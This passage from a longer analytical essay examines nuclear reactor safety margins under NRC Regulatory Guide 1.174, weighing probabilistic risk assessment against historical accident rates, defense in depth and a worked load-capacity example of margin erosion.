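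A regulator could define a margin in terms of the probability of exceeding a limit, for example by requiring at least a 95 percent chance that the cladding stays within its temperature limit. It matters whether this probability takes account of how rare the accident is. Let f be the yearly frequency of a certain pipe break, and q the chance that the cladding exceeds its limit once the pipe has broken.

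A rule that q may not exceed 5 percent is equally strict for common and rare breaks. If the rule instead limits f × q to 10⁻⁶ per year, q may be 10 percent when f is 10⁻⁵ per year, and 100 percent when f is 10⁻⁶ per year. At 100 percent, the plant does not need to be able to survive the break, and the "margin" has become another risk target. For owners who use a realistic model, the present cladding rule limits q.

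### How independent the guide's rule is

As written, the third principle of Regulatory Guide 1.174 requires a decision about margin that is separate from the risk estimate and based mostly on separate evidence. The definition of the margin is less independent of the estimate, and most ways around the principle involve changing what the margin is measured against.

The NRC says that engineers nearly always assess margins and defense in depth "without any quantification of risk". For defense in depth, it does not accept PRA results as the only evidence that the layers are balanced, and it requires a qualitative check for shared causes of failure, even though PRAs model some of them. Its guidance on margins contains no such restriction, and it encourages owners to use risk analysis to help show that the principles are met. But the NRC also holds that no single analysis is sufficient, which would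 presumably rule out relying on a PRA alone.

The acceptance criteria are a weaker point because an owner may propose revised ones. The need to allow for uncertainty in the analysis and data suggests that the case for a revision should rest on physical evidence, but the NRC does not rule out arguing from the rarity of an accident. The July 2026 proposal would explicitly allow "risk-informed" alternatives to fixed limits. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports the agency's reasoning that many limits on temperature, pressure and dose reflect what people knew when the rules were written. This is a good reason to update a limit when new experiments justify it, but it does not explain why a low accident frequency should also count. Owners would still have to maintain sufficient margins, though under the existing guidance they could measure those margins against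 the revised criterion.

The requirement to meet codes and standards also allows a trade-off between hardship to the owner and safety benefit. The NRC lets owners use an alternative to a code if it provides an acceptable level of quality and safety, or if following the code would cause hardship "without a compensating increase" in quality and safety. An owner claiming hardship could presumably use a risk figure to argue that the safety benefit is small. Once the NRC approves the alternative, it counts toward sufficient margins just as the code would.

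An exemption is another way around a limit in a regulation. The NRC includes exemption requests among the changes the guide covers, so an owner who uses the guide to support an exemption with risk figures still has to meet the third principle.

The NRC seems to have resisted risk arguments most where it already had an established physical test. Kee and Johnson found it willing to accept PRA for deciding how long equipment may be out of service and how often owners must test it, where the original limits came mostly from engineering judgment. It was more reluctant to accept PRA for deciding whether debris could interfere with core cooling after an accident. The industry wanted to resolve that problem with PRA because physical changes to the plants would be expensive and expose workers to radiation. When Kee and Johnson wrote in 2016, no plant had yet succeeded. Their account of the NRC's motives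 is an interpretation, based partly on their experience applying PRA in the industry.

Ferrante and colleagues propose going further by treating safety margin as an input to defense in depth instead of a separate principle, although they do not want PRA to replace either. Under their approach, strong layers of defense elsewhere might make up for a weak margin. To prevent this, the NRC would have to keep a separate requirement that the margin be sufficient.

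Reviewers use judgment to decide whether a margin is sufficient. A reviewer who has just seen an excellent risk figure may be more willing to accept a thin margin, and the guidance does not prevent this.

Because the guide is not binding, an owner could in theory propose a method without the third principle, but would still have to give the NRC reasonable assurance that the public is adequately protected. The July 2026 proposal would put the requirement to maintain margins and defense in depth into the regulations, for alternative criteria and for owners who use risk figures to approve their own changes. The requirement would have more legal force, but owners could more easily change the limits it depends on.

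## Whether a good risk estimate is enough

Even if the margin requirement had more legal force, an owner who took the pessimistic end of the risk range and still met the target could ask what purpose it served. The case for a non-waivable margin has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A risk estimate leaves out some of the ways a plant can fail.
2. Nobody can reliably say how much risk the omissions add.
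3. A margin protects against some of the omitted failures, and it does so even if nobody knows how likely they are.
4. An acceptable risk estimate therefore does not make the margin redundant.

A margin can be useful without being worth its cost. A regulator who forbids owners to give up a margin when their risk estimate is good therefore needs a reason beyond the margin's usefulness, such as evidence that owners would make these decisions badly.

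### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

The NRC divides the uncertainty in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) into three kinds. One is parameter uncertainty, which concerns the numbers that analysts put into the model, such as how likely an operator is to make a mistake. The NRC points out that the probability distributions for these numbers express what analysts believe about them, assuming the model is correct.

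Model uncertainty is doubt about whether a model's assumptions and equations describe the plant well enough. Experts disagree, for example, about how to represent human performance and how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave when they lose cooling. When there are a few well-developed alternatives, analysts can give each one a probability, as they do with competing theories about how often strong earthquakes occur. More often, they choose one model and repeat the calculation with other assumptions to see whether the answer changes much.

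Completeness uncertainty is uncertainty about the risk from whatever the calculation leaves out. Some omissions are choices, as a PRA may not cover accidents that happen while a reactor is shut down, even though methods exist for analyzing them. Other risks are left out because there is no accepted method for analyzing them, and the NRC's example is the effect of how well a company is organized. There are also failures that nobody has thought of. The NRC says the size of an unanalyzed contribution to risk is "difficult (if not impossible)" to determine.

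The owner who takes the pessimistic end of the range has mostly dealt with the first kind of uncertainty. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report that explains and defends the NRC's use of PRA, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) found that published ranges for core damage frequency (CDF) usually span a factor of ten or more. These ranges typically reflect uncertain input values, but they do not include doubts about the model or accidents outside its scope.

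Past risk estimates have sometimes had large omissions. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 analyzed that year's fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama only briefly, and analysts developed detailed fire models later. Early studies also concentrated on reactors running at power, but a French study in 1990 found that accidents during shutdown and at low power could, under some conditions, contribute about as much to CDF as accidents at full power. If the two contributions were equal, a PRA of full-power operation alone would give half the true total.

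An incomplete PRA can still overestimate the total CDF. Leaving out an accident sequence can only lower the calculated CDF, because CDF is a sum of nonnegative terms, but leaving out a defense, such as a repair that operators might improvise, raises it. The input frequencies can also be too high. Siu and colleagues note that early PRAs relied on expert judgment for the frequencies of some initiating events, and that these turned out to be higher than later statistics supported.

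Errors in a PRA matter less when the decision concerns a change in risk, because owners calculate the risk before and after the change with the same model and many of the errors cancel. If a PRA omits shutdown accidents and the change does not affect them, the omission makes no difference to the calculated increase. The NRC accepts this reasoning and suggests that owners design their changes so that they do not affect anything the PRA leaves out.

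This works only for omissions that someone can name. An owner can show that a change has no effect on shutdown accidents, but not that it has no effect on a type of failure nobody has identified. Raising a reactor's power changes temperatures, flows and stresses in much of the plant, so it is presumably more likely to cause a failure that nobody anticipated than testing one valve less often. The first premise is therefore a stronger reason to keep margins for some changes than for others, although the NRC's third principle applies to all of them.

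### Predicted and recorded accidents

If PRAs leave out a large part of the risk, reactors should have more accidents than the calculations predict. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, compared the historical record with figures for three new reactor designs. Areva had estimated a CDF of 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ for its EPR, and Westinghouse had estimated 5.09 × 10⁻⁷ for its AP1000. Officials of India's state nuclear operator had given 10⁻⁷ for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam.

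By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had accumulated 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counted eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in that time: two at Saint-Laurent in France, three at Fukushima in Japan, and one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany. That is about one in 1,900 reactor-years. At the rate Areva gave for the EPR, the expected number of such accidents would have been about 0.01.

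Raju then calculated how likely it was that the true rate was as low as the manufacturers' figures. The method starts by treating all accident rates as equally plausible and then updates on the record. If T is the number of reactor-years, n the number of accidents and λ₀ the claimed rate, and λ₀T is small, the probability that the true rate is no higher than λ₀ is approximately

(λ₀T)ⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)!

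For the EPR's figure, λ₀T is about 0.0108 and n is 8, which gives a probability of roughly 5 × 10⁻²⁴. Raju warned against taking such values literally and repeated the calculation assuming that reactors had become steadily safer. The probability rose to 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ but was still negligible.

That second calculation is less conclusive than it looks, because Raju assumed that safety had improved at most 50-fold since the early reactors. The EPR's claimed rate is more than 700 times lower than the historical average, so this assumption almost ruled out that rate in advance. The comparison is also between predictions for new designs and accidents at older ones. It is good evidence that reactors as a group have been less safe than 10⁻⁷ would imply, but it does not test the PRAs of the reactors in the historical record.

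Other authors made similar estimates after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Siu and colleagues collected several, including two by Cochran and one by Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence, and added their own for American water-cooled reactors.

| Estimate | Accidents counted | Reactor-years | Core-damage accidents per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran, 2011 | 11 | 14,400 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
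| Cochran, 2012 | 6 | 15,400 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence, 2012 | 4 | 14,500 | 2 × 10⁻⁴, after a downward adjustment |
| Siu and colleagues, United States only | 1 | about 3,840 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

Much of the variation comes from disagreement about which accidents to count. Raju included an accident at Saint-Laurent that melted 50 kilograms of fuel, while Lelieveld and coauthors counted only Chernobyl and the three Fukushima reactors. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) found no authoritative and comprehensive public record of accidents and had to reconstruct one. It put the chance of a major accident somewhere in the world in a five-year period at 14 percent if only the highest level on the international scale counts, and at 67 percent if level 4 or above counts.

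*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives the world total as three or five core-damage events, depending on whether Fukushima counts as one or three. Raju counted the Fukushima reactors separately because each had also contributed to the total operating time. That is the right way to get an average rate per reactor, but one tsunami caused all three accidents, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than three for judging how reliable the rate is. Counting them as one did not change Raju's conclusion.

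Siu and colleagues' more basic objection is that these estimates treat all reactors as interchangeable. In the United States, the PRA results for boiling-water reactors alone range from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁵. Plants have also changed since Three Mile Island, partly because of what PRAs revealed. Siu and colleagues conclude that global statistics are too coarse for regulatory decisions, although a large gap between the statistics and the PRAs should prompt analysts to examine their methods.

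The American figures allow a fairer comparison. For 61 reactors, the average CDF in owners' recent estimates was about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. If that had been the true rate throughout, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years would have been about 17 percent, so Three Mile Island is only weak evidence against it. But the record is consistent with much higher rates too. Siu and colleagues' uncertainty range for the American rate runs from 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁴, and its upper end is 16 times the owners' average.

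*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, reports that earlier comparisons "almost universally" found that PRAs greatly underestimate the risk. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018), Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues take the middle position that PRA's defects matter most when analysts use it to state a plant's total risk. They think analysts should combine it with statistics from experience, including statistics on precursors, which are events that could have led to an accident but did not. The accident record makes it plausible that PRAs miss a substantial part of the risk, but nobody can tell from it how much, because the effect of omissions can't be separated from differences between countries and improvements over time.

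### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, approached the problem through the reliability of the argument behind an estimate. Their subject was catastrophic risks, such as the possibility that a physics experiment might destroy the Earth, but their reasoning applies to any very low figure. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has calculated it on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

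P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a PRA gives a CDF of 10⁻⁶ per year. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance that the model is badly wrong, and that the CDF is 10⁻³ if it is. The expected frequency is then

(10⁻⁶ × 0.99) + (10⁻³ × 0.01) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

This is eleven times the reported figure, and about 91 percent of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Improving the plant or the analysis until the PRA gives 10⁻⁷ would lower the total only to about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. If the PRA had given 10⁻⁴, the same correction would have raised the figure by only 9 percent. The correction therefore matters most for plants with the lowest estimates. Siu and colleagues report estimates for new designs of between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶.

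Is 1 percent a reasonable estimate of the chance of serious error? Ord and colleagues break the soundness of an argument into three parts: the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculations. Experts have made mistakes in all three. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones.

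They also cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This is weak evidence about a PRA that several teams of engineers have reviewed. But it would be surprising if PRAs were a thousand times more reliable, and even an error rate of one in 100,000 would be ten times the reported 10⁻⁶.

The safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, is a more relevant example. Physicists had estimated that the chance of it producing a dangerous form of matter was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument had relied on the Earth's long survival without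 allowing for the fact that nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. Their corrected limit on the risk was 10⁻¹², lower than the original, so the collider was no more dangerous than its builders had thought, despite the flaw in the argument.

This example supports an objection that Ord and colleagues discuss, that extra uncertainty could lower the true risk as easily as raise it. They reply that when the reported figure is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. The reply is convincing for figures like 10⁻⁴⁰, which a physicist mentioned at a conference on catastrophic risks, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). It is reasonable for a CDF of 10⁻⁷. But a CDF estimate of 10⁻⁴ could well be too high or too low, and Kee and Johnson report a consensus in the nuclear industry that the required methods substantially overestimate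 the risk from fires.

The other uncertain number is the CDF if the model is wrong. If it is 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻³, the total in the example is only twice the reported figure, but if it is 10⁻², the total is about a hundred times that figure. The formula is a good reason to distrust very low estimates, but it cannot produce reliable estimates to replace them.

### Putting the missing risk into the estimate

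An owner could accept all of this and offer to add the missing term. If the corrected CDF is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and the target is 10⁻⁴, the plant still passes easily. The NRC already accepts similar corrections, such as extending the PRA to cover more types of accident, multiplying a result by an adjustment factor, or comparing it with a stricter guideline. The accident record also provides a rough value for the CDF when the PRA is badly wrong, which seemed impossible to know. The owner could use the historical rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁴. With a 1 percent chance that the PRA is badly wrong, the total would be about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

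The objection is partly right. People can roughly guess the size of what they have left out, so the second premise is too strong if it means that nobody can say anything about it. However, the historical rate comes from reactors that mostly had to maintain margins of some kind, so it includes whatever protection those margins gave. An owner who wants to give up a margin cannot assume that rate would stay the same without it.

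A lower risk target would also encourage the wrong improvements. Suppose the NRC responded to the formula by setting a target of 10⁻⁵, just below the corrected figure of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. If the owner eliminated every accident in the PRA, the total would still be 10⁻⁵. To reduce it much further, the owner would have to make the plant safer in the case where the PRA is wrong, for example by adding a margin. If the margin halved the CDF in that case, the total would fall to about 6 × 10⁻⁶, but the owner could not use the PRA to show that the margin would have this effect.

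The owner might propose treating the margin as one more item in the corrected estimate and trading it for some other safety measure. Someone with well-founded probabilities for everything, including their own mistakes, could make that trade sensibly without a separate rule about margins. But real owners have money at stake and must choose a number that nobody can check. Changing the assumed chance of serious error from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would reduce the corrected total in the original example from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, and a reviewer would struggle to show that either choice was wrong.

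A separate margin requirement makes the chosen probability of error less important, which is one reason for the "non-waivable" part of the rule. This reason depends on how people are likely to use estimates as well as on the mathematics, and it would be weaker if analysts with no stake in the result chose the probability.

### What a margin can absorb

Cladding temperature illustrates the third premise most clearly. If the calculated peak is 200 °F below the limit, the plant can tolerate any combination of errors that adds less than 200 °F, such as pumps delivering less water than expected or fuel giving off more heat. Engineers do not need to know how likely each error is, or even to have thought of it, as long as its effect is to heat the cladding. Extra strength can also protect a pressure vessel against unforeseen problems, as it did at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a thin steel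 lining held after acid had eaten away the thick steel above it.

Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, argues that designers across engineering use safety strategies both to reduce estimated probabilities of injury and to cope with hazards that have no meaningful probability. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, compared the two approaches. They found PRA particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures, but in most applications uncertainties prevent it from giving an objective probability of failure. They conclude that probabilistic design should not replace safety factors, which they consider indispensable for dangers that have no meaningful probability.

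In a passage that Kee and Johnson quote, Doorn and Hansson warn that PRA may lead to "a one-sided focus" on dangers that can be given meaningful probabilities. They think this is especially serious for security threats. That makes sense, because a saboteur can choose the weakest point in a plant, and past failure rates are a poor guide to that choice. But a regulator would also have to judge how often each method is wrong before concluding that a failed margin should always override a good risk estimate.

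The location of the margin also matters. Extra room below the cladding limit does not keep seawater out of a building. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami disabled all but one. Raju uses this to show how misleading a calculation can be if it treats failures as independent. If each generator had a 10 percent chance of failing in a year, the chance of 12 failing independently would be about 10⁻¹¹. The example is a simplification because actual PRAs allow for some shared causes, but they include only those that analysts have identified, at frequencies the analysts have estimated.

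A higher seawall, or generators on higher ground, would have provided a margin against the flood, but someone would first have had to recognize flooding as a danger. Margins therefore depend on foresight too, though less than a PRA does, because a designer has to choose the right quantity to protect but doesn't have to list every event that could affect it. Fuel temperature is a good choice because many different accidents end by overheating the fuel, whereas a margin in flood height helps only with floods.

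Defense in depth is more useful than a wider margin when a failure takes a completely different route from the one the margin covers. In *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) gave the example of smoke. Fire PRAs at the time covered damage from flames and heat but left out smoke, so the committee suggested that regulators might require barriers to contain smoke and protect sensitive equipment, which they could do without calculating how often smoke would cause an accident.

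The traditional approach of using margins and layers of protection can also miss accidents. Engineers had designed many plants this way before PRA revealed that cooling water could escape through a connected low-pressure system, potentially bypassing the containment building. A regulator who relied only on margins would have missed this accident for longer. The argument for margins therefore supports keeping them alongside PRA, not in place of it.

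### Structuralists, rationalists and how much is enough

A regulator who requires margins because of unknown dangers has no obvious way to decide how large they should be. The ACRS raised this problem in the same 1999 letter, complaining that "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" had delayed reasonable changes. For example, there was reluctance to develop new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes because the tubes were one of the plant's barriers. Similar concerns had delayed rules for software-based control systems.

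*On the Role of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informed Regulation*, a paper by Sorensen, Apostolakis, Kress and Powers that was attached to the letter, explains how the structuralist and rationalist schools decide what protection a plant needs. Structuralists repeatedly ask, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" They require a containment building and emergency plans however unlikely an accident is. Rationalists start with numerical risk targets and use a PRA to check whether the plant meets them before deciding what to add.

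Rationalists think that better PRAs reduce the need for extra protection, while structuralists think that some layers of protection should remain however good the analysis becomes. The ACRS noted that a consistent rationalist might conceivably approve a reactor with no containment building if its calculated frequency of large early releases was low enough.

Sorensen and coauthors proposed a compromise in which regulators would keep the structuralist approach for the main lines of defense and use the rationalist approach for details. Every plant would still have to both prevent accidents and limit their consequences. The ACRS illustrated this with fires in places where cables for duplicate systems run close together. To estimate how often such fires occur, analysts multiply a recorded fire rate by subjective guesses about what fraction of fires are large enough and in the wrong place. Because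 this part of the PRA is weak, the committee thought strict controls and regular inspections were suitable here.

The paper presents the compromise as temporary, on the view that the rationalist model will ultimately provide the better theory once PRAs can deal adequately with most of the important phenomena. Nearly two decades later, in the 2018 version of Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC still said that analysts could not explicitly assess how organizational performance affects risk. That is a reason not to give up margins in the expectation that PRA will soon be complete, though it does not prove the structuralists right.

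According to the paper, neither school has a reliable way to tell when a plant has enough defense in depth. Both end up relying on knowledgeable people to discuss the uncertainties and agree. The ACRS tried to improve on this by proposing a limit on uncertainty. A design would have to meet targets for CDF and large early release frequency (LERF), and the uncertainty in its LERF would also have to stay below a set value. If it did not, the designer would have to improve the containment, for example, or lower the LERF until the uncertainty was acceptable.

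This would be more objective than an unexplained appeal to defense in depth, but it covers only the uncertainty that a PRA can calculate. The committee suggested making the limit strict enough to allow for the uncertainty that a PRA can't calculate. To choose such a limit, regulators would have to judge how large that uncertainty is, and the difficulty of doing so is what led them to require extra protection.

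NRC's *Defense-in-Depth Observations and Detailed History*, a staff survey of statements about defense in depth, shows that experts broadly agree plants need it because knowledge is incomplete, but agree little on how to test whether a plant has enough. One proposal would limit containment failure to fewer than 1 in 100 severe core-damage accidents. Another would accept any combination of backup systems and barriers that meets the risk guidelines. The second proposal would make a good risk estimate sufficient, since a plant would have enough defense in depth whenever its PRA results met those guidelines.

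The lack of a derived number is a real weakness of safety margins, but risk targets also rest partly on choices. The CDF target of 10⁻⁴ began as a proposal from expert advisers, and the 0.1 percent in the health objectives was chosen too. Regulators can also set a definite margin without deriving it from a probability. An owner knows exactly what a limit of 2,200 °F requires, even if nobody can say how many accidents it prevents. A stronger objection is that vague requirements, such as "sufficient" margins, give an owner no way to know in advance what reviewers will accept.

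### When a margin does more harm than good

Margins cost money, and Sorensen and coauthors accept that the structuralist approach has sometimes placed an excessive burden on owners. They also observe that regulators have responded more vigorously when a PRA shows a gap in safety than when it shows that a rule or a piece of equipment contributes little to safety. If regulators add protection more readily than they remove it, unnecessary margins will accumulate.

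Kee and Johnson put the cost of maintaining a PRA at about $1 million a year for a site with two reactors. The analyses for the dispute over debris and core cooling cost up to about $7 million. An owner who has to pay for both a PRA and the original margins may see little reason to do the PRA, and could then miss the kind of accident that only a PRA would have revealed.

A margin can also move risk from one group to another. In the debris dispute, the workers who altered the plants would certainly have received a large dose of radiation, while the public would have benefited only if a rare accident occurred. A rule that required margins without exception could therefore cause more harm than it prevented.

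A non-waivable margin does not have to be that rigid, because the rule only prevents an owner from using a low risk estimate to justify an exemption. The regulator could reject an owner's claim that an accident is too rare to matter, since that claim relies on the calculation whose omissions justified the margin. It could still consider an objection that the work would expose 50 people to radiation, because others can measure that harm. But to decide whether the dose was worth accepting, the regulator would need some idea of how much protection the margin gave, and for failures that nobody has foreseen, that will be largely guesswork.

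## How margins are defined and measured

Measuring the protection that margins give became more urgent in the late 1990s, when deregulated electricity markets pushed owners to get more from existing reactors. Owners made many changes at once, including raising power, running longer between refuelings and extending the plants' working lives. In 1998 a regulators' committee at the Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), named the possible erosion of safety margins as a subject for research.

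The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency then set up an expert group, whose final report was the *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007). The group was concerned that a plant could meet every rule and still end up far from its original design. Owners did not test every small change individually, and experts feared that the combined effect of several changes could be larger than the sum of their separate effects.

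Changes in calculation methods made the erosion harder to see. Some owners could not meet the acceptance criteria at higher power with the old pessimistic methods, so they switched to more realistic ones, which they often said would "liberate" extra margin. Suppose the old method gives a peak cladding temperature of 1,150 °C and a realistic method gives 1,000 °C for the same reactor. If the owner raises power until the realistic method also gives 1,150 °C, the calculated gap below the 1,204 °C limit is still 54 °C, but the cladding would get about 150 °C hotter in an accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Implications of Power Uprates on Safety Margins of Nuclear Power Plants* (2004) likewise reports that utilities tend to exploit safety analyses that are more pessimistic than necessary.

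Nobody knew how large the original margins were. Critics of the 1970s rules pointed out that crude, pessimistic models could not show how far a plant was from its limits. Nor could anyone prove that combining pessimistic assumptions gave a pessimistic result, because a reactor's response is not proportional to each assumption. Governments funded about two decades of experiments and computer modeling, largely to find out how large the margins were. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, once realistic models were usable, analysts mostly used them to justify changes to plants and rarely went back to measure the margins.

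### Two definitions that can move in opposite directions

The IAEA's *Safety margins of operating reactors* (2003) defines a safety margin as the difference or ratio, in physical units, between the value at which a system or component fails and the actual value in the plant. Often neither value is known precisely, so for practical purposes the IAEA uses the difference between the regulator's acceptance criterion and the calculated value.

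The Nuclear Energy Agency's experts instead took the term's usual, implicit meaning in the nuclear industry to be the distance from the safety limit to the onset of damage. They considered a plant's margin adequate if the plant stayed below the limit. The difference matters when a limit changes. If a regulator raises the cladding limit from 1,204 to 1,250 °C and nothing else changes, the margin grows by 46 °C under the IAEA's practical definition but shrinks by 46 °C under the experts' definition.

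The IAEA also defines a "probabilistic safety margin", the difference between a risk target and the calculated risk. The term is still used, although it does not describe a margin in a physical quantity. *Specification on the key features of efficient and integrated safety engineering process* (Linnosmaa, Alanen and colleagues, 2021), written for a European research project, illustrates both kinds of margin with the IAEA's 2003 diagrams and adds a third kind for human actions.

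Even with an agreed definition, the calculated margin depends on who does the calculation. The IAEA cites a comparison in which analysts applied five methods of estimating uncertainty to one Japanese experiment on a small pipe break and got significantly different results for the cladding temperature. The IAEA concluded that margins vary significantly even when experienced analysts use the best available computer models, and called for more standard procedures.

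A plant also has many margins. *The Problem of Safety Margin Assessment within the Risk-Informed Regulation* (Izquierdo Rocha, Hortal Reymundo and colleagues, 2017), written at Spain's nuclear regulator, distinguishes several for each accident. One is between the severe accident that engineers analyze and the milder real ones it represents, another is between the calculated result and the limit, and a third is between the limit and the failure of the barrier. Others apply to the amount of radioactivity released and the dose that people receive. Engineers cannot add these margins up because some are in degrees and others in units of pressure or radiation. Izquierdo Rocha and colleagues conclude that engineers can describe the margin of a whole plant only qualitatively.

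### Margins in the IAEA's framework for decisions

The International Nuclear Safety Group, a panel of experts that advises the IAEA, set out a general scheme for combining risk results with other evidence in *A Framework for an Integrated Risk Informed Decision Making Process* (IAEA, 2011). Its principles for any decision include that "safety margins are maintained" and that defense in depth is maintained. This wording sounds stricter than the NRC's because it omits "sufficient", but the group also refers to "adequate" margins and allows proposals that would change them, subject to detailed scrutiny.

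The group lets the importance of each kind of evidence vary with the decision, which could allow a good risk figure to make up for a thin margin. However, it wants decision-makers to check that each option meets the requirements of every element, and to refine any option that fails an essential one, before they compare options. A risk assessment can still influence the requirements, for example by adding accidents that a plant must be able to survive.

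The group treats probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) as only one input, partly because some serious events had occurred that existing analyses did not predict. It also expects margins to help in accidents worse than those the designers planned for, for example by allowing a containment building to withstand more pressure than its design required. The 2011 framework refers readers to the Nuclear Energy Agency's action plan for more detail on margins. The IAEA's *Considerations on Performing Integrated Risk Informed Decision Making* (2020) later added practical advice on choosing and combining the factors.

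### From accident sequences to a single frequency

The action plan's solution to the problem of incompatible units was to express every margin as a probability. Analysts using the method go through five steps:

1. They list the accident sequences that could threaten a limit. The list starts from the accidents that the plant's designers considered and the sequences in its PRA, and covers failures of safety systems as well as help from ordinary equipment.
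2. They estimate how often each sequence occurs.
3. They simulate each sequence with a realistic computer model and allow for uncertainty in the inputs and the model. The result is a probability distribution for the load, such as the peak cladding temperature.
4. They compare the load with the capacity, which also has a distribution, and calculate the chance that load exceeds capacity.
5. They multiply this chance by the frequency of the sequence, add up the results for all the sequences, and repeat the calculation for the plant as it would be after the change.

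If L is the load, C is the capacity, and the two are independent, the chance in the fourth step is

p = P(L ≥ C) = ∫ f_C(c) [ ∫_c^∞ f_L(l) dl ] dc

Here f_L and f_C are the probability densities of load and capacity. The inner integral is the chance that the load reaches a particular temperature c. The outer one averages that chance over all the temperatures at which the cladding might fail. The fifth step is then

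exceedance frequency = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

where each f is the yearly frequency of a whole sequence, including any equipment failures in it.

An ordinary PRA has a similar sum, but it normally counts each sequence as either all success or all core damage, based on success criteria such as "two pumps are enough". A sequence that ends 5 °C below the limit then counts the same as one that ends 500 °C below it. The action plan's method assigns part of each sequence's frequency to damage, so a thinner margin affects the result. The NRC has also sponsored work that examined the margins of selected PRA sequences in this way, by quantifying their uncertainty.

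Capacity distributions are hard to obtain because few experiments test fuel or containment buildings to failure. Analysts therefore usually replace the distribution with a fixed safety limit and calculate the chance that the load exceeds it. This is cautious only if failure is very unlikely at or below the limit.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recommends separating uncertainty that comes from chance, such as which pump happens to fail, from uncertainty that comes from ignorance, such as not knowing how well steam cools a damaged core. An analysis can do this with two nested loops. The outer loop picks one possible state of the world, and the inner loop calculates the accident frequencies if that state is the true one. The resulting range of frequencies shows how much the answer depends on ignorance. This method requires a very large number of simulations, and experts had not fully agreed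 on how to include ignorance in the analysis.

The group tried its method on two small examples: a power increase at Kori Unit 3 in South Korea, and an increase from 125 to 1,100 square feet in the area of the screens that keep debris out of emergency pumps. The screen change was the subject of the long American dispute over debris and core cooling, but the group warned that its simplified model could not support any conclusion about it.

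### A worked example

Suppose a certain pipe break would heat the cladding to 1,000 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 60 °C. Suppose also that the cladding fails at 1,204 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 30 °C. (Using 1,204 °C as the average point of failure keeps the example simple. A cautious regulator would set the limit well below that point.)

If load and capacity both follow normal distributions, the gap between them does too. Its average is 204 °C and its standard deviation is

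√(60² + 30²) ≈ 67 °C

The cladding fails if the gap is zero or less. A gap of zero is about 3.04 standard deviations below the average, so the chance of failure is about 0.0012, or 1 in 850.

Now suppose the owner raises the reactor's power and the average load rises to 1,040 °C. The average gap falls to 164 °C, or 2.44 standard deviations, and the chance of failure rises to about 0.0072. The owner has given up a fifth of the distance in degrees, and failure has become six times as likely. But if the pipe breaks only once in 100,000 reactor-years, the added frequency is

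10⁻⁵ × (0.0072 − 0.0012) = 6 × 10⁻⁸ per year

That is far below 10⁻⁶, the NRC's boundary for a very small increase in core damage frequency (CDF).

Small changes can erode a margin. Suppose, using the same figures, that the owner raises the load in four steps of 10 °C. The first step adds about 0.0007 to the chance of failure and the fourth adds about 0.0025, more than three times as much, because each step moves a denser part of the load distribution into the range where cladding fails. If the owner assessed each step separately against the original plant, the effects would appear to total 0.0029 instead of the true 0.0061.

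These results depend heavily on the tails of the distributions, the rare values far from the average. The table compares three shapes with the same averages and standard deviations. In the first, load and capacity are uniform, so every value within a fixed range is equally likely and values outside it are impossible. In the last, the gap follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose heavy tails make extreme values more common than in a normal distribution.

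| Shape | Chance of failure, load 1,000 °C | Chance of failure, load 1,040 °C | Added frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal | 0.0012 | 0.0072 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Heavy-tailed | 0.0067 | 0.0121 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

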